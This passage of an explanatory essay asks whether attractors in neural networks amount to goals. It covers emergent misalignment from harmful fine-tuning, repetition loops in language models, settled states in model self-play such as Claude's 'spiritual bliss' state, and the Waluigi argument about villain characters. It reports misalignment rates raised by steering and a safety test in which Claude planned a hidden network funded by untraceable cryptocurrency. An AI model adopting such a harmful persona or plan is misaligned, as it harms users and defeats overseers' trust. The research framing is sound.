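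It is also doubtful that the general solution is a new goal of doing harm. Some questions drew many harmful answers and others almost none. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. This suggests that part of the effect comes from losing earlier safety training, which could happen without the model acquiring a new goal.

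Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components called features. In four models, fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They then steered the models by strengthening or weakening single features as the models ran. Steering raised misalignment rates to as much as 62 percent in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

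Steering acts like the push h in the two-dip system and does not change the weights. The same trained weights can therefore produce broadly harmful or mostly harmless behavior, depending on a condition that the person running the model controls.

### When the order of training matters

If training has several attractors, earlier training can affect where later training ends, as in hysteresis. For example, suppose a small model computes f(x) = cx + dx³, where the weights c and d start at 0 and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps. One training example requires f(1) = 1 and another requires f(2) = 8.

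| Training | Final c | Final d | f(1), should be 1 | f(2), should be 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, then second | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 8 |
| Second example, then first | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 | 7.12 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Each example by itself can be fit by any weight setting on a line, and training stops at the first point it reaches on that line. The second stage of training then moves the weights off the first line, and the model partly forgets what it had learned. If we train on both examples together, only one setting fits, and the order no longer matters. Order has a lasting effect in this model because the first example is removed before the second is added.

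Emergent misalignment seems fairly easy to reverse. Wang, la Tour and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could undo it, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Stopping the harmful training isn't enough, because the weights don't change back on their own.

This doesn't show that the misaligned state is only a shallow dip, because new training data change the loss, and so change the landscape as well as pushing the weights across it. A test for two attractors would keep the landscape fixed, as Ozbudak and colleagues did with bacteria that started fully on or fully off. We could train an aligned model and a misaligned one on the same mixture of data for a long time and see whether they end up behaving alike. If they stayed different, the training itself would be bistable, whereas convergence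 would mean that the original difference was a delay in forgetting.

### From the larger volume to the goal

Suppose a general solution has a much larger volume than a narrow one. Concluding that the network will have the general goal requires, first, that volume predicts what training finds. This is most plausible when the volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, because only a very strong optimizer bias could reverse such a difference. If the volumes are close, the optimizer or the starting weights can easily determine the outcome.

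Most studies of the volume hypothesis concern training from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from one particular setting of the weights and often moves only a short way from it. A solution could therefore fill most of weight space and still be out of reach. The relevant volume is then the volume near the starting point, which can favor a different solution, just as a ball released at −0.5 rolls into the left-hand dip however large the right-hand basin is.

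The inference also works only if the function determines what the network will do in new situations. A function defined on every possible input does this, at least for a network with no memory of earlier inputs. But researchers can check behavior only on a limited set of inputs. Mingard and colleagues identified a function by its answers on a test set, and Scherlis and Belrose compared versions of Pythia on 20 passages of text. If we compared CoinRun agents only on levels with the coin at the end, a coin-seeking agent and an end-seeking agent that made the same moves would count as one function. We would add their volumes together, and we couldn't tell from the total which agent we had.

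Testing on more varied inputs reduces this problem, but each new test distinguishes between only some of the remaining goals. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but not whether it was trying to reach the wall at the end or just to keep moving right. To distinguish between those two goals, we would need a level that continues beyond the wall.

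## Repetition loops in text written by language models

A language model can have attractors while in use, unlike a network that sorts photographs, because it runs many times in a row to write a text. On each run, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A program called a sampler then picks one token and adds it to the text, which becomes the next input. The model and the sampler together therefore form a dynamical system whose state is the current input text.

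A language model sometimes settles into repeating one phrase or sentence until it reaches its length limit. These loops are a hard case for the view that attractors are goals, because nobody builds a language model to repeat itself.

### Why a cycle is unavoidable without chance

The simplest sampler, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Suppose the model's context window holds a fixed number of recent tokens, and each new token replaces the oldest. The next token then depends only on the window. Since there are finitely many possible windows, one must eventually recur unless the text stops, and from then on the text repeats exactly.

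For example, a model with a vocabulary of two letters, a and b, and a window of two letters might write b after aa, ab or ba, and a after bb. Starting from aa, it writes bbabbabba and so on forever. There are only four possible windows, so one had to repeat within four steps.

The argument works for any weights, even random ones, but it can't be used to predict how soon the cycle will start. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. Real loops often begin within a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so something else must draw the text into them.

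### Each repetition makes another more likely

Holtzman and colleagues brought wide attention to repetition loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and noticed a positive feedback in them. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

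More than 90 percent of the tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. Even the random strings showed this effect, although the probabilities of ordinary sentences, which start out higher, rose faster. Only about 0.02 percent of the sentences in the training articles repeat the sentence before, so the articles contain little that would teach this pattern directly.

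### Can chance end a loop?

Most samplers draw the next token at random, with a temperature controlling the randomness, as in the noisy memory networks. At 0 the sampler is greedy and always takes the most likely token, at 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and above 1 it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. If every token keeps some chance, the text can leave any loop, but whether it does depends on how fast the chance of escape shrinks as the loop repeats.

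*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates the probability that a loop survives several more repetitions by multiplying the probabilities of each repetition. Two toy loops show how much the result depends on the pattern.

- If the chance of repeating is always 0.9, the loop survives 10 more chances to escape with probability 0.35 and 50 more with probability 0.005. It ends with certainty, on the tenth step on average.
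- If the chance of repeating after k repeats is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, it is 1/2 at first, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of all these numbers is about 0.29, which is the probability that the loop never ends. A loop that survives the first five steps has a 97 percent chance of lasting forever.

A loop can last forever only if the chances of escape at each repetition add up to a finite total. In the first toy loop the total grows without limit, while in the second it is 1. But if the second loop runs in a fixed window that holds only 20 copies, the chance of escape stops shrinking at about one in a million, so the loop will end after about a million more repetitions on average.

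Chen and Wang measured how likely eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, were to escape repetition loops. After 200 repetitions, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy was about 0.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, as in the first toy loop. In Qwen3-8B it was about 0.00016, so the loop would last about 6,300 more copies if the chance stayed at that level.

Many samplers can also make it impossible to leave the loop. With a threshold of 0.9, a common method called top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With this setting, 71 to 100 percent of the passages they tested, depending on the model, were locked at every token through the last ten repetitions, compared with none without top-p.

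However, a loop can last without being locked, because a tiny chance of escape makes little difference in a text of 3,000 tokens. When Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output, such as tables and lists, 59 of 360 texts looped to the length limit with the recommended sampler. At a similar temperature, without discarding any tokens, 53 did.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Loops can also form when each input is a whole text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions, an approximate limit cycle in which each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds earlier.

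The resemblance score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds before. On English sentences, the scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A direct paraphrase would score only about 0.32 against its original.

The cycle was fairly robust. It persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts or four models from round to round. It also persisted as they raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense. When they altered 5 percent of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When they told the model to avoid the previous version as well, it settled into a cycle of three.

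The method probably strengthened these cycles. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable, which is close to greedy decoding. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles. Still, a cycle makes sense for any reversible task, since the earlier wording is always a good paraphrase of the new one. Translating back and forth between two languages gave a score of 0.87. Conversations between models can also settle, as Ko and Geiping (2026) report in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

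### Inside a loop

Researchers usually attribute the copying in repetition loops to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that certain neurons then amplify the copying. Neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and neurons in the top layers push the output toward it.

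Repetition loops may not have a single mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition that examples in the prompt induce, and found that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. The attention heads that mattered in the first few repetitions also differed from those that mattered in later ones. Removing induction heads to prevent loops would harm the model, because models also use these heads to learn from examples in a prompt (*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

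Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared models' internal activity at the same token in successive cycles of a loop. As the models fell into loops, this activity became almost identical from one cycle to the next, and their uncertainty about the next token dropped toward zero. The text had often repeated the same few ideas in different words before the wording itself began to repeat. A program that checks only for repeated strings would therefore detect the loop late.

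### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training answers, looped in 4 percent. The small model looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

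Pipis and colleagues suspected that loops come from imperfect learning, and built a simple task to show how. A walker has to get from a start point to a hub, then take the correct path out of five. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct step 70 percent of the time and returns to the start 30 percent of the time. Suppose a model learns everything except which path is correct. At the hub, it divides the 70 percent equally among the five paths, giving each 14 percent. Returning to the start, at 30 percent, is then the most likely move, so a greedy walker, which always takes the most likely move, goes back and forth between the start and the hub.

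The trained transformers behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, they reached the target 5.5 percent of the time, while picking a path at random would have reached it 20 percent of the time. The loop arises even though most of the probability is still on moving forward.

Another experiment reproduced the difference between the two toy loops. When one in a thousand training examples showed a walker going endlessly back and forth, the probability of returning climbed toward 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

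### How common loops are

The rate of looping depends heavily on the model, the task and the sampler. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prevented open models from stopping before 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Models | Share of texts that loop |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to 16,000 tokens, temperature 1 (Roush and colleagues) | Ten open models | 95–100% with most samplers |
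| The same | Six newer open models | 56–81% |
| Mathematics, greedy decoding (Roush and colleagues) | Small open reasoning models | 50–61% |
| Structured output, recommended settings (Chen and Wang) | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 21%, 16% |
| Prose, recommended settings (Chen and Wang) | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0%, 7% |
| Problems chosen to provoke loops (Duan and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% |
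| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, both with reasoning | 5%, 5% |

The studies define a loop differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The two closed models in the last row date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Neither looped on ordinary contest problems. Loops are also rare when a model is allowed to stop on its own. In one of Roush and colleagues' tests of long writing, at least 90 percent of the texts were coherent and free of loops at temperature 1. So loops are now mainly a problem for smaller open models, greedy decoding, and texts that continue past the point where the model would have stopped.

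### Remedies

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend a temperature of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap. In a version of their task where the training walkers sometimes tried wrong paths, raising the temperature to 1 freed most walkers from loops, but they took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

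Another approach is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but this also penalizes necessary repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a case where a strong penalty caused 22 of a model's 30 attempts at writing code to run to the length limit with worsening syntax.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents DRY, a method that instead penalizes a token for continuing a copied passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the passage's length. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't count matches across line breaks, colons or quotation marks. Chen and Wang showed that DRY can therefore fail to stop loops made of short lines. They added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. The table gives their results for 1,800 pieces of structured output from five models.

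| Sampler | Texts that loop to the limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 319 | – |
| With DRY | 150 | Mathematics scores 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 0 | About the same as DRY |
| With the count penalty alone | 1 | Fewer distinct items in lists than with DRY |

Preventing loops doesn't guarantee good writing. When Roush and colleagues forced texts to run to 16,000 tokens, DRY cut the share that looped from nearly all to about a third, but their judged quality hardly changed.

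All these remedies leave the model's weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues instead trained their model on artificially repeated sentences so that each copy would make the next less likely. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Is a loop a goal?

A repetition loop has many of the properties of an attractor. Once the context contains enough copies of a sentence, the model keeps producing it, whatever text came before them. The loop also resists disturbance. Many loops withstand a fixed penalty on repeated tokens, which acts like the steady push on a lake. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, a typical fixed penalty left at least 77 percent of the passages locked in a loop. A more direct test would be to change a word in one copy and see whether the loop resumes. It probably would if the other copies were still in the context.

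A loop is not a goal by the design-or-selection criterion, however, because developers don't want loops and the training text rarely contains them. Training complicates this slightly because it rewards good predictions, and in a document that has already repeated a line 50 times, another copy is a good prediction. Training can therefore reward a model for predicting the rest of a loop without rewarding it for starting one.

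Repeated text can be a correct answer or a failure, depending on what the user asked for. When Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat a passage several times, the models succeeded in more than 90 percent of cases without the DRY repetition penalty, but in only about 10 percent with it.

Someone who holds that attractors are goals can accept the loop as a weak goal, like that of the marble in the bowl. This view is consistent and correctly predicts that a text deep in a loop will usually stay there. But it gives the model an enormous number of goals, since almost any sentence can become a loop after enough repetitions. We could combine them into a single goal, "repeat something", but the results of blocking loops give little support for this. In one set of tests, DRY eliminated all 123 loops with long unbroken runs of text, while loops with very short runs rose from 70 to 83. A few texts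 may have moved from one loop to another, but most of the blocked loops were not replaced.

Counting the loop as a goal also makes failure hard to describe, as the occupied-basin criterion did. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, OpenThinker3-1.5B began a contest problem sensibly, then repeated a fact about how the puzzle's words are formed until it ran out of space. On this view, the model's goal changed from solving the problem to repeating the fact, and it achieved the new goal completely. It is much more natural to say that the model got stuck. When the researchers gave the same unfinished text to the larger QwQ-32B, that model continued without looping and made substantial progress.

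The defender could instead require a goal to survive a wider range of disturbances. Many loops would then fail, because changing the sampler removes them even though the weights stay the same. But useful behavior can fail too. When Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B fix software bugs with top-p sampling, it fixed 36 of 100 at temperature 1 and none at temperature 2. A requirement to withstand that change would exclude bug fixing, which the developers wanted. The paraphrase cycle would probably qualify as a goal even though it was unwanted, because it survives changes of prompt, model and wording.

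The defender might reply that only disturbances that occur in normal use should count. Someone would then have to define normal use, just as someone had to choose the reference distribution for measuring basins. If normal use means the settings that developers recommend, many loops qualify again, since 319 of Chen and Wang's 1,800 texts looped until they reached the limit under those settings.

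## Settled states in conversations between language models

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the pair forms a dynamical system whose state is the conversation so far. These conversations, known as self-play, can fall into a repetition loop, or they can settle more loosely, keeping to one subject and mood while the wording keeps changing.

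### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known case appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behavior. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed profuse thanks and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it emerged without intentional training.

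The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 sampled conversations, about 96 times on average. Emoji use varied much more. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent of the conversations, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them. The figure of 90 to 100 percent applies only to the early philosophical phase. Ko and Geiping, among others, later applied it to the whole progression, though Anthropic says only that "most" conversations followed it.

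The state also appeared in automated safety tests that assigned Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of the test conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one of these, an auditing program was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and Claude's messages began with plans for a hidden network funded by untraceable cryptocurrency and ended with short Buddhist phrases.

When the two copies could end their conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but hadn't reached the spiritual phase.

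### How later Claude models end

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, varying the wording of an instruction to act freely.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
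| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

In these tests, the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

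A new round of training can therefore replace one settled state with another, even within a single company's models. Still, all these models showed what Anthropic calls a "lack of directedness" when they had no outside objective. Some pairs first invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping looked for settled states in models from several companies by having them debate. Two agents debated for 20 turns on each of 20 topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms. One had instructions to support a position and the other to oppose it. The agents were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed pairs).

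To compare debates, the researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lay close together. They then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly differences in how the models talked. Self-play debates started in a shared region of this space and moved apart, and each model's final messages tended toward a region of its own.

Ko and Geiping used a separation score to measure whether each model's conversations ended in a separate region. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of the most similar other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own endings from their center. They treated any score above 1 as evidence that a model's region was separate. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

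That threshold is too low. The score always equals

1 + (the other model's spread + squared distance between the two centers) / own spread

so it can't fall below 1. Suppose two models each end at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between their endings is 2, so the score is 2 although nothing distinguishes them. A high score can also come from a small spread. Gemini Flash's center is only about 0.28 from that of its nearest neighbor, GPT-4o mini, and a typical Gemini Flash ending lies about 0.27 from its own center.

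The scores don't show that the regions coincide either, because groups in a space with many dimensions can be distinct even when their centers are this close. Ko and Geiping also calculated a silhouette, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. It was 0.066 when they grouped the endings by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic, so the endings do group by model, but only weakly.

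Further checks make some other explanations unlikely. When both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", the models still separated, so the opposing roles didn't cause the separation. When the researchers repeated selected debates three times with different random choices, the endings fell in similar regions.

If all of a model's debates approached a single state, its debates on different topics should be closer together at the end than in their first messages. This held for three of the eight models. For the other five, the spread grew, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus, which debated for only ten turns. But the agents' instructions mentioned the topic throughout, so the topic was an external condition, and each topic could have its own attractor.

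### Unequal pull in mixed pairs

When two different models debated, their endings were on average 23.6 percent closer together than their self-play endings. Ko and Geiping also measured each model's pull, which is how far it moved from its own self-play ending toward its partner's. A pull of 0 means the model did not move toward its partner's self-play ending, and a pull of 1 means it moved all the way there.

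| Model | Separation score in self-play | Average pull toward partners |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.59 |

Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and influenced them most. In self-play it often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did this more when they debated with it. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its figure comes from a single partner, GPT-4o mini. Gemini Flash's self-play endings were the most tightly clustered, yet it still moved more than halfway toward its partners, so consistent endings in self-play don't guarantee resistance to a partner's influence.

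Part of the measured pull may be an artifact of chance. Suppose a model usually ends at (0, 0) and its partner at (1, 0), but by chance the model's self-play debate ended at (0, 1). If the model ends at (0, 0) as usual in the mixed debate, its measured pull is 0.5, even though the partner had no effect. Ko and Geiping corrected their measure of sideways movement for chance variation, but not their measure of pull. But some of the influence is real, because chance alone would not bring the two models' endings closer together on average.

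### Which models reach the spiritual phases

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with itself, with no task and a prompt that offered complete freedom. A judging model sorted the transcripts into six phases. The researchers counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as the bliss state.

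DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. One Grok dialogue turned into an endless account of what seems to be an invented lawsuit, and one between copies of GPT-4.1 nano ended with offers to format a document.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Different definitions of bliss may explain some of the conflict. Anthropic counted long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas a Sonnet 4.5 dialogue that Lopez-Sola and colleagues classified as bliss ends in quiet phrases about gratitude and silence. Their prompt also encouraged the models to explore whatever "calls to you", which may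 have invited reflection.

The opening message also mattered. With DeepSeek, all five dialogues that began with "Hello!" reached the bliss state, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did, even though the prompt was the same. We would expect this if the conversation had more than one basin under the same conditions. But three dialogues is a small sample, and they might have reached the bliss state if they had run longer.

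Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested one model at a time. They told it to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model wrote a continuation, they asked what direct subjective experience there was, if any. Two Gemini models reported an experience in 66 and 96 percent of trials, and five GPT and Claude models did so in every trial. After writing about Roman history instead, six of the seven models never reported an experience, but Claude Opus 4 did in 82 percent of trials. It also reported one in every trial with no task.

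Berg and colleagues also asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives. Answers after the self-referential prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.628 after the history task and 0.587 after a task about consciousness as a concept. The researchers interpret the higher similarity as a sign of a shared attractor. But the differences are small, and the test overstates their significance because it treats 9,591 pairs of answers as independent when they come from only about 139 answers. All the models had also followed the same unusual instruction, which could make their answers alike without any attractor.

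### How a conversation might get there

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the bliss state to a small bias that grows through repetition. When an image generator repeatedly copies its own output, a bias too slight to notice in one picture can turn the image into a caricature. A slight bias toward spiritual talk could grow in the same way when two copies of Claude respond to each other.

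A toy model shows what this explanation requires. Let x be the tone of a message, from −1 (cold) to +1 (ecstatic), and suppose the reply has the tone

tanh(kx + b)

where k is how strongly the model mirrors its partner and b is a small lean toward warmth. With b = 0.01 and k = 0.5, the conversation settles at about 0.02, which is almost neutral. With the same lean and k = 1.5, a conversation that starts at 0 passes 0.85 within 13 replies. The lean alone isn't enough, because replies must also exaggerate the tone of the messages they answer.

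With k = 1.5, the toy model has a second attractor near −0.85, and a conversation that starts at −0.05 ends there. So if the amplification explanation is right, an opening that is cold or hostile enough might lead to an opposite settled state. In the debates, the agents moved toward warmth even though they began on opposing sides. On Ko and Geiping's scale from −1 to 1, agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones.

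Another explanation is that models drift away from the character developers train them to play, usually a helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping describe 2026 work by Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. During long conversations, models move along this axis away from the assistant character, especially when the subject is the model's own nature or the user is emotionally vulnerable. Earlier work by Li and colleagues found substantial drift within eight rounds when a Llama model talked to itself. Two copies of a model with no task also lack the user requests that would normally keep bringing them back to the assistant role.

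Drift explains why a conversation leaves the assistant character, but not why it ends in gratitude and silence. The ending may come from the training data. The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that developers never fully specified the assistant character, so models fill it in with patterns from their training. Human writing contains plenty about mystical experience and machines becoming conscious. The models that reached the bliss state in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' dialogues came from four companies, but they share much of their training text, and some may have learned from the outputs of others.

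These explanations are compatible. Training could give the models a tendency, the lack of a user could weaken their hold on the assistant role, and feedback between the copies could amplify that tendency. The changes between Claude generations suggest that the later, more deliberate stages of training matter a good deal, since the human writing the models learned from probably changed much less.

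### The Waluigi argument

In a 2023 essay on the "Waluigi effect", Cleo Nardo made a more pessimistic prediction about where conversations settle. Nardo argued that a chatbot's contrary character is an attractor, unlike its intended character. The effect is named after a video-game villain who is the counterpart of the hero Luigi.

1. A language model continues a text by weighing up which characters could have produced it so far.
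2. A well-behaved character and a villain who is pretending to be well behaved can produce the same text, so good behavior never rules out the villain.
3. One clearly bad act does rule out the well-behaved character.
4. A conversation can therefore switch from the good character to the villain, but not back.
5. Over a long enough conversation, the switch will happen.

Premise 1 is reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but less secure for one also trained to behave in a certain way, since the additional training can favor one character whatever the text suggests.

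Premise 2 is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Suppose the model gives the villain a weight of 1 percent, and the villain would reveal itself on any given turn with a probability of 5 percent. After 50 turns of good behavior, the villain's weight has fallen to about 0.08 percent, because a villain would probably have revealed itself by then. A villain that never reveals itself would keep its full weight, but it would also never do anything bad. However long the conversation lasts, the total probability of a reveal is at most the original 1 percent.

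The conclusion in step 5 requires that the character itself can change during the conversation. If a good character becomes bad with a probability of 0.1 percent per turn and never reforms, the character will be bad in about 63 percent of conversations after 1,000 turns. But if a bad character also reforms with a probability of 1 percent per turn, the character is bad in only about 9 percent of conversations in the long run. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 3 and the claim that bad characters never reform. Stories contain villains who reform and decent people who lapse and apologize, so a model that has learned from them should give some probability to a bad character becoming good again.

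The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Persona drift supports the weaker claim that a model doesn't hold its intended character indefinitely. Emergent misalignment shows that a broadly harmful character can be easy to reach, although it comes from changing the weights. Self-play conversations have mostly moved away from harmful characters. The bliss state exaggerates the assistant's friendliness instead of inverting it, and Claude reached it even from a harmful role in Anthropic's safety tests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models dangerous requests after their dialogues and found that every model with room to improve responded safely more often than before, although the gain for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. None of this rules out a harmful settled state in conversations where someone deliberately steers toward one.

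### Is "attractor" the right word?

Studies of self-play and self-reference have focused more on testing whether conversations with different openings end similarly than on testing whether a conversation returns to its settled state after a disturbance.

| Study | How the openings varied | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Several open prompts, and assigned tasks | 30 turns, or up to 50 with tasks |
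| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Different wordings of one instruction | 30 turns |
| Ko and Geiping | 20 topics, opposing or neutral roles | 20 turns |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Mostly "Hello!", with some arithmetic for DeepSeek | 60 messages |
| Berg and colleagues | Self-referential prompt in several wordings | One continuation, then a question |

In their main experiments, none of the researchers interrupted a settled conversation to see whether it would recover. Random sampling slightly disturbs a conversation at every word, so a state that lasts for 30 messages has survived many small disturbances. The safety tests also suggest some resistance to disturbance, because the auditor kept pressing for something else while Claude's messages grew more spiritual. But neither shows how large a disturbance the state can withstand. The researchers who altered words between rounds of paraphrasing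 came closer to testing whether a system returns to its settled state, though on a much simpler task.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues' phase measurements add some support. In the four models that reached the bliss state, the phase then stopped changing, as it would near a stable fixed point. The scale ends at the sixth phase, so a conversation there could have fallen back but not gone further. The researchers also came close to testing a disturbance when they gave models survey questions with the finished dialogue still in the input. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions about its worldview, although it answered all of them without the dialogue. The conversation had a lasting influence, but the researchers didn't then let the two copies go on talking.

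Researchers could test this directly by letting a conversation settle, replacing one message with something unrelated, such as a question about train times, and continuing for another 50 turns. Since the system's state is the whole conversation, replacing one message out of 60 is a small disturbance. Replacing the last 10 or 30 would be a larger one. The number of replaced messages at which conversations stop returning to the settled state would measure its ecological resilience, and the number of turns they need to return would measure its engineering resilience.

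The test also needs fresh conversations that begin with the same unrelated message used to interrupt the settled ones. If 90 percent of the interrupted conversations return but only 20 percent of the fresh ones reach the same state, the earlier text is holding the conversation in a basin. If both figures are near 90 percent, the basin probably covers most starting points, and the message may not have pushed the conversation out of it. Researchers would also have to exclude conversations that have shrunk to a repeated emoji, because an ordinary repetition loop could explain why they persist.

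### Whose goal would it be?

If a settled state is a goal, it could belong to the model, to the character the model is playing, or to the pair. A goal of the model should persist when the model talks to other partners. Claude Haiku's settled state is therefore the strongest candidate for a goal of the model, since Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way toward its partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way toward its only partner, so the state it reached in self-play is weaker evidence of how it would behave with other models.

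If a goal belongs to the character, it should change when the character changes, even if the weights stay the same. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran one DeepSeek dialogue in which both copies played tax accountants and one in which both played accountants who help clients evade taxes. Neither dialogue reached the bliss state. This is weak evidence that the state belongs to a character that talks freely about itself, and not to everything the weights can produce.

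Berg and colleagues' work is relevant to distinguishing a model from the character it plays. When they weakened internal features related to deception and role-play in a Llama model, it claimed to be conscious in 96 percent of trials, compared with 16 percent when they strengthened the same features. They suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, and that its claims to be conscious may be more honest. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned first-person descriptions of experience from human writing and may reproduce them without representing this as role-play.

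In dynamical terms, the goal belongs most naturally to the pair, because the state and the rule of motion both involve two speakers. In the toy model, each copy has the lean b, but a conversation reaches 0.85 only because both copies mirror and exaggerate. But a pair has no plans or wishes, so it would have this goal only in the same weak sense as the marble in the bowl.

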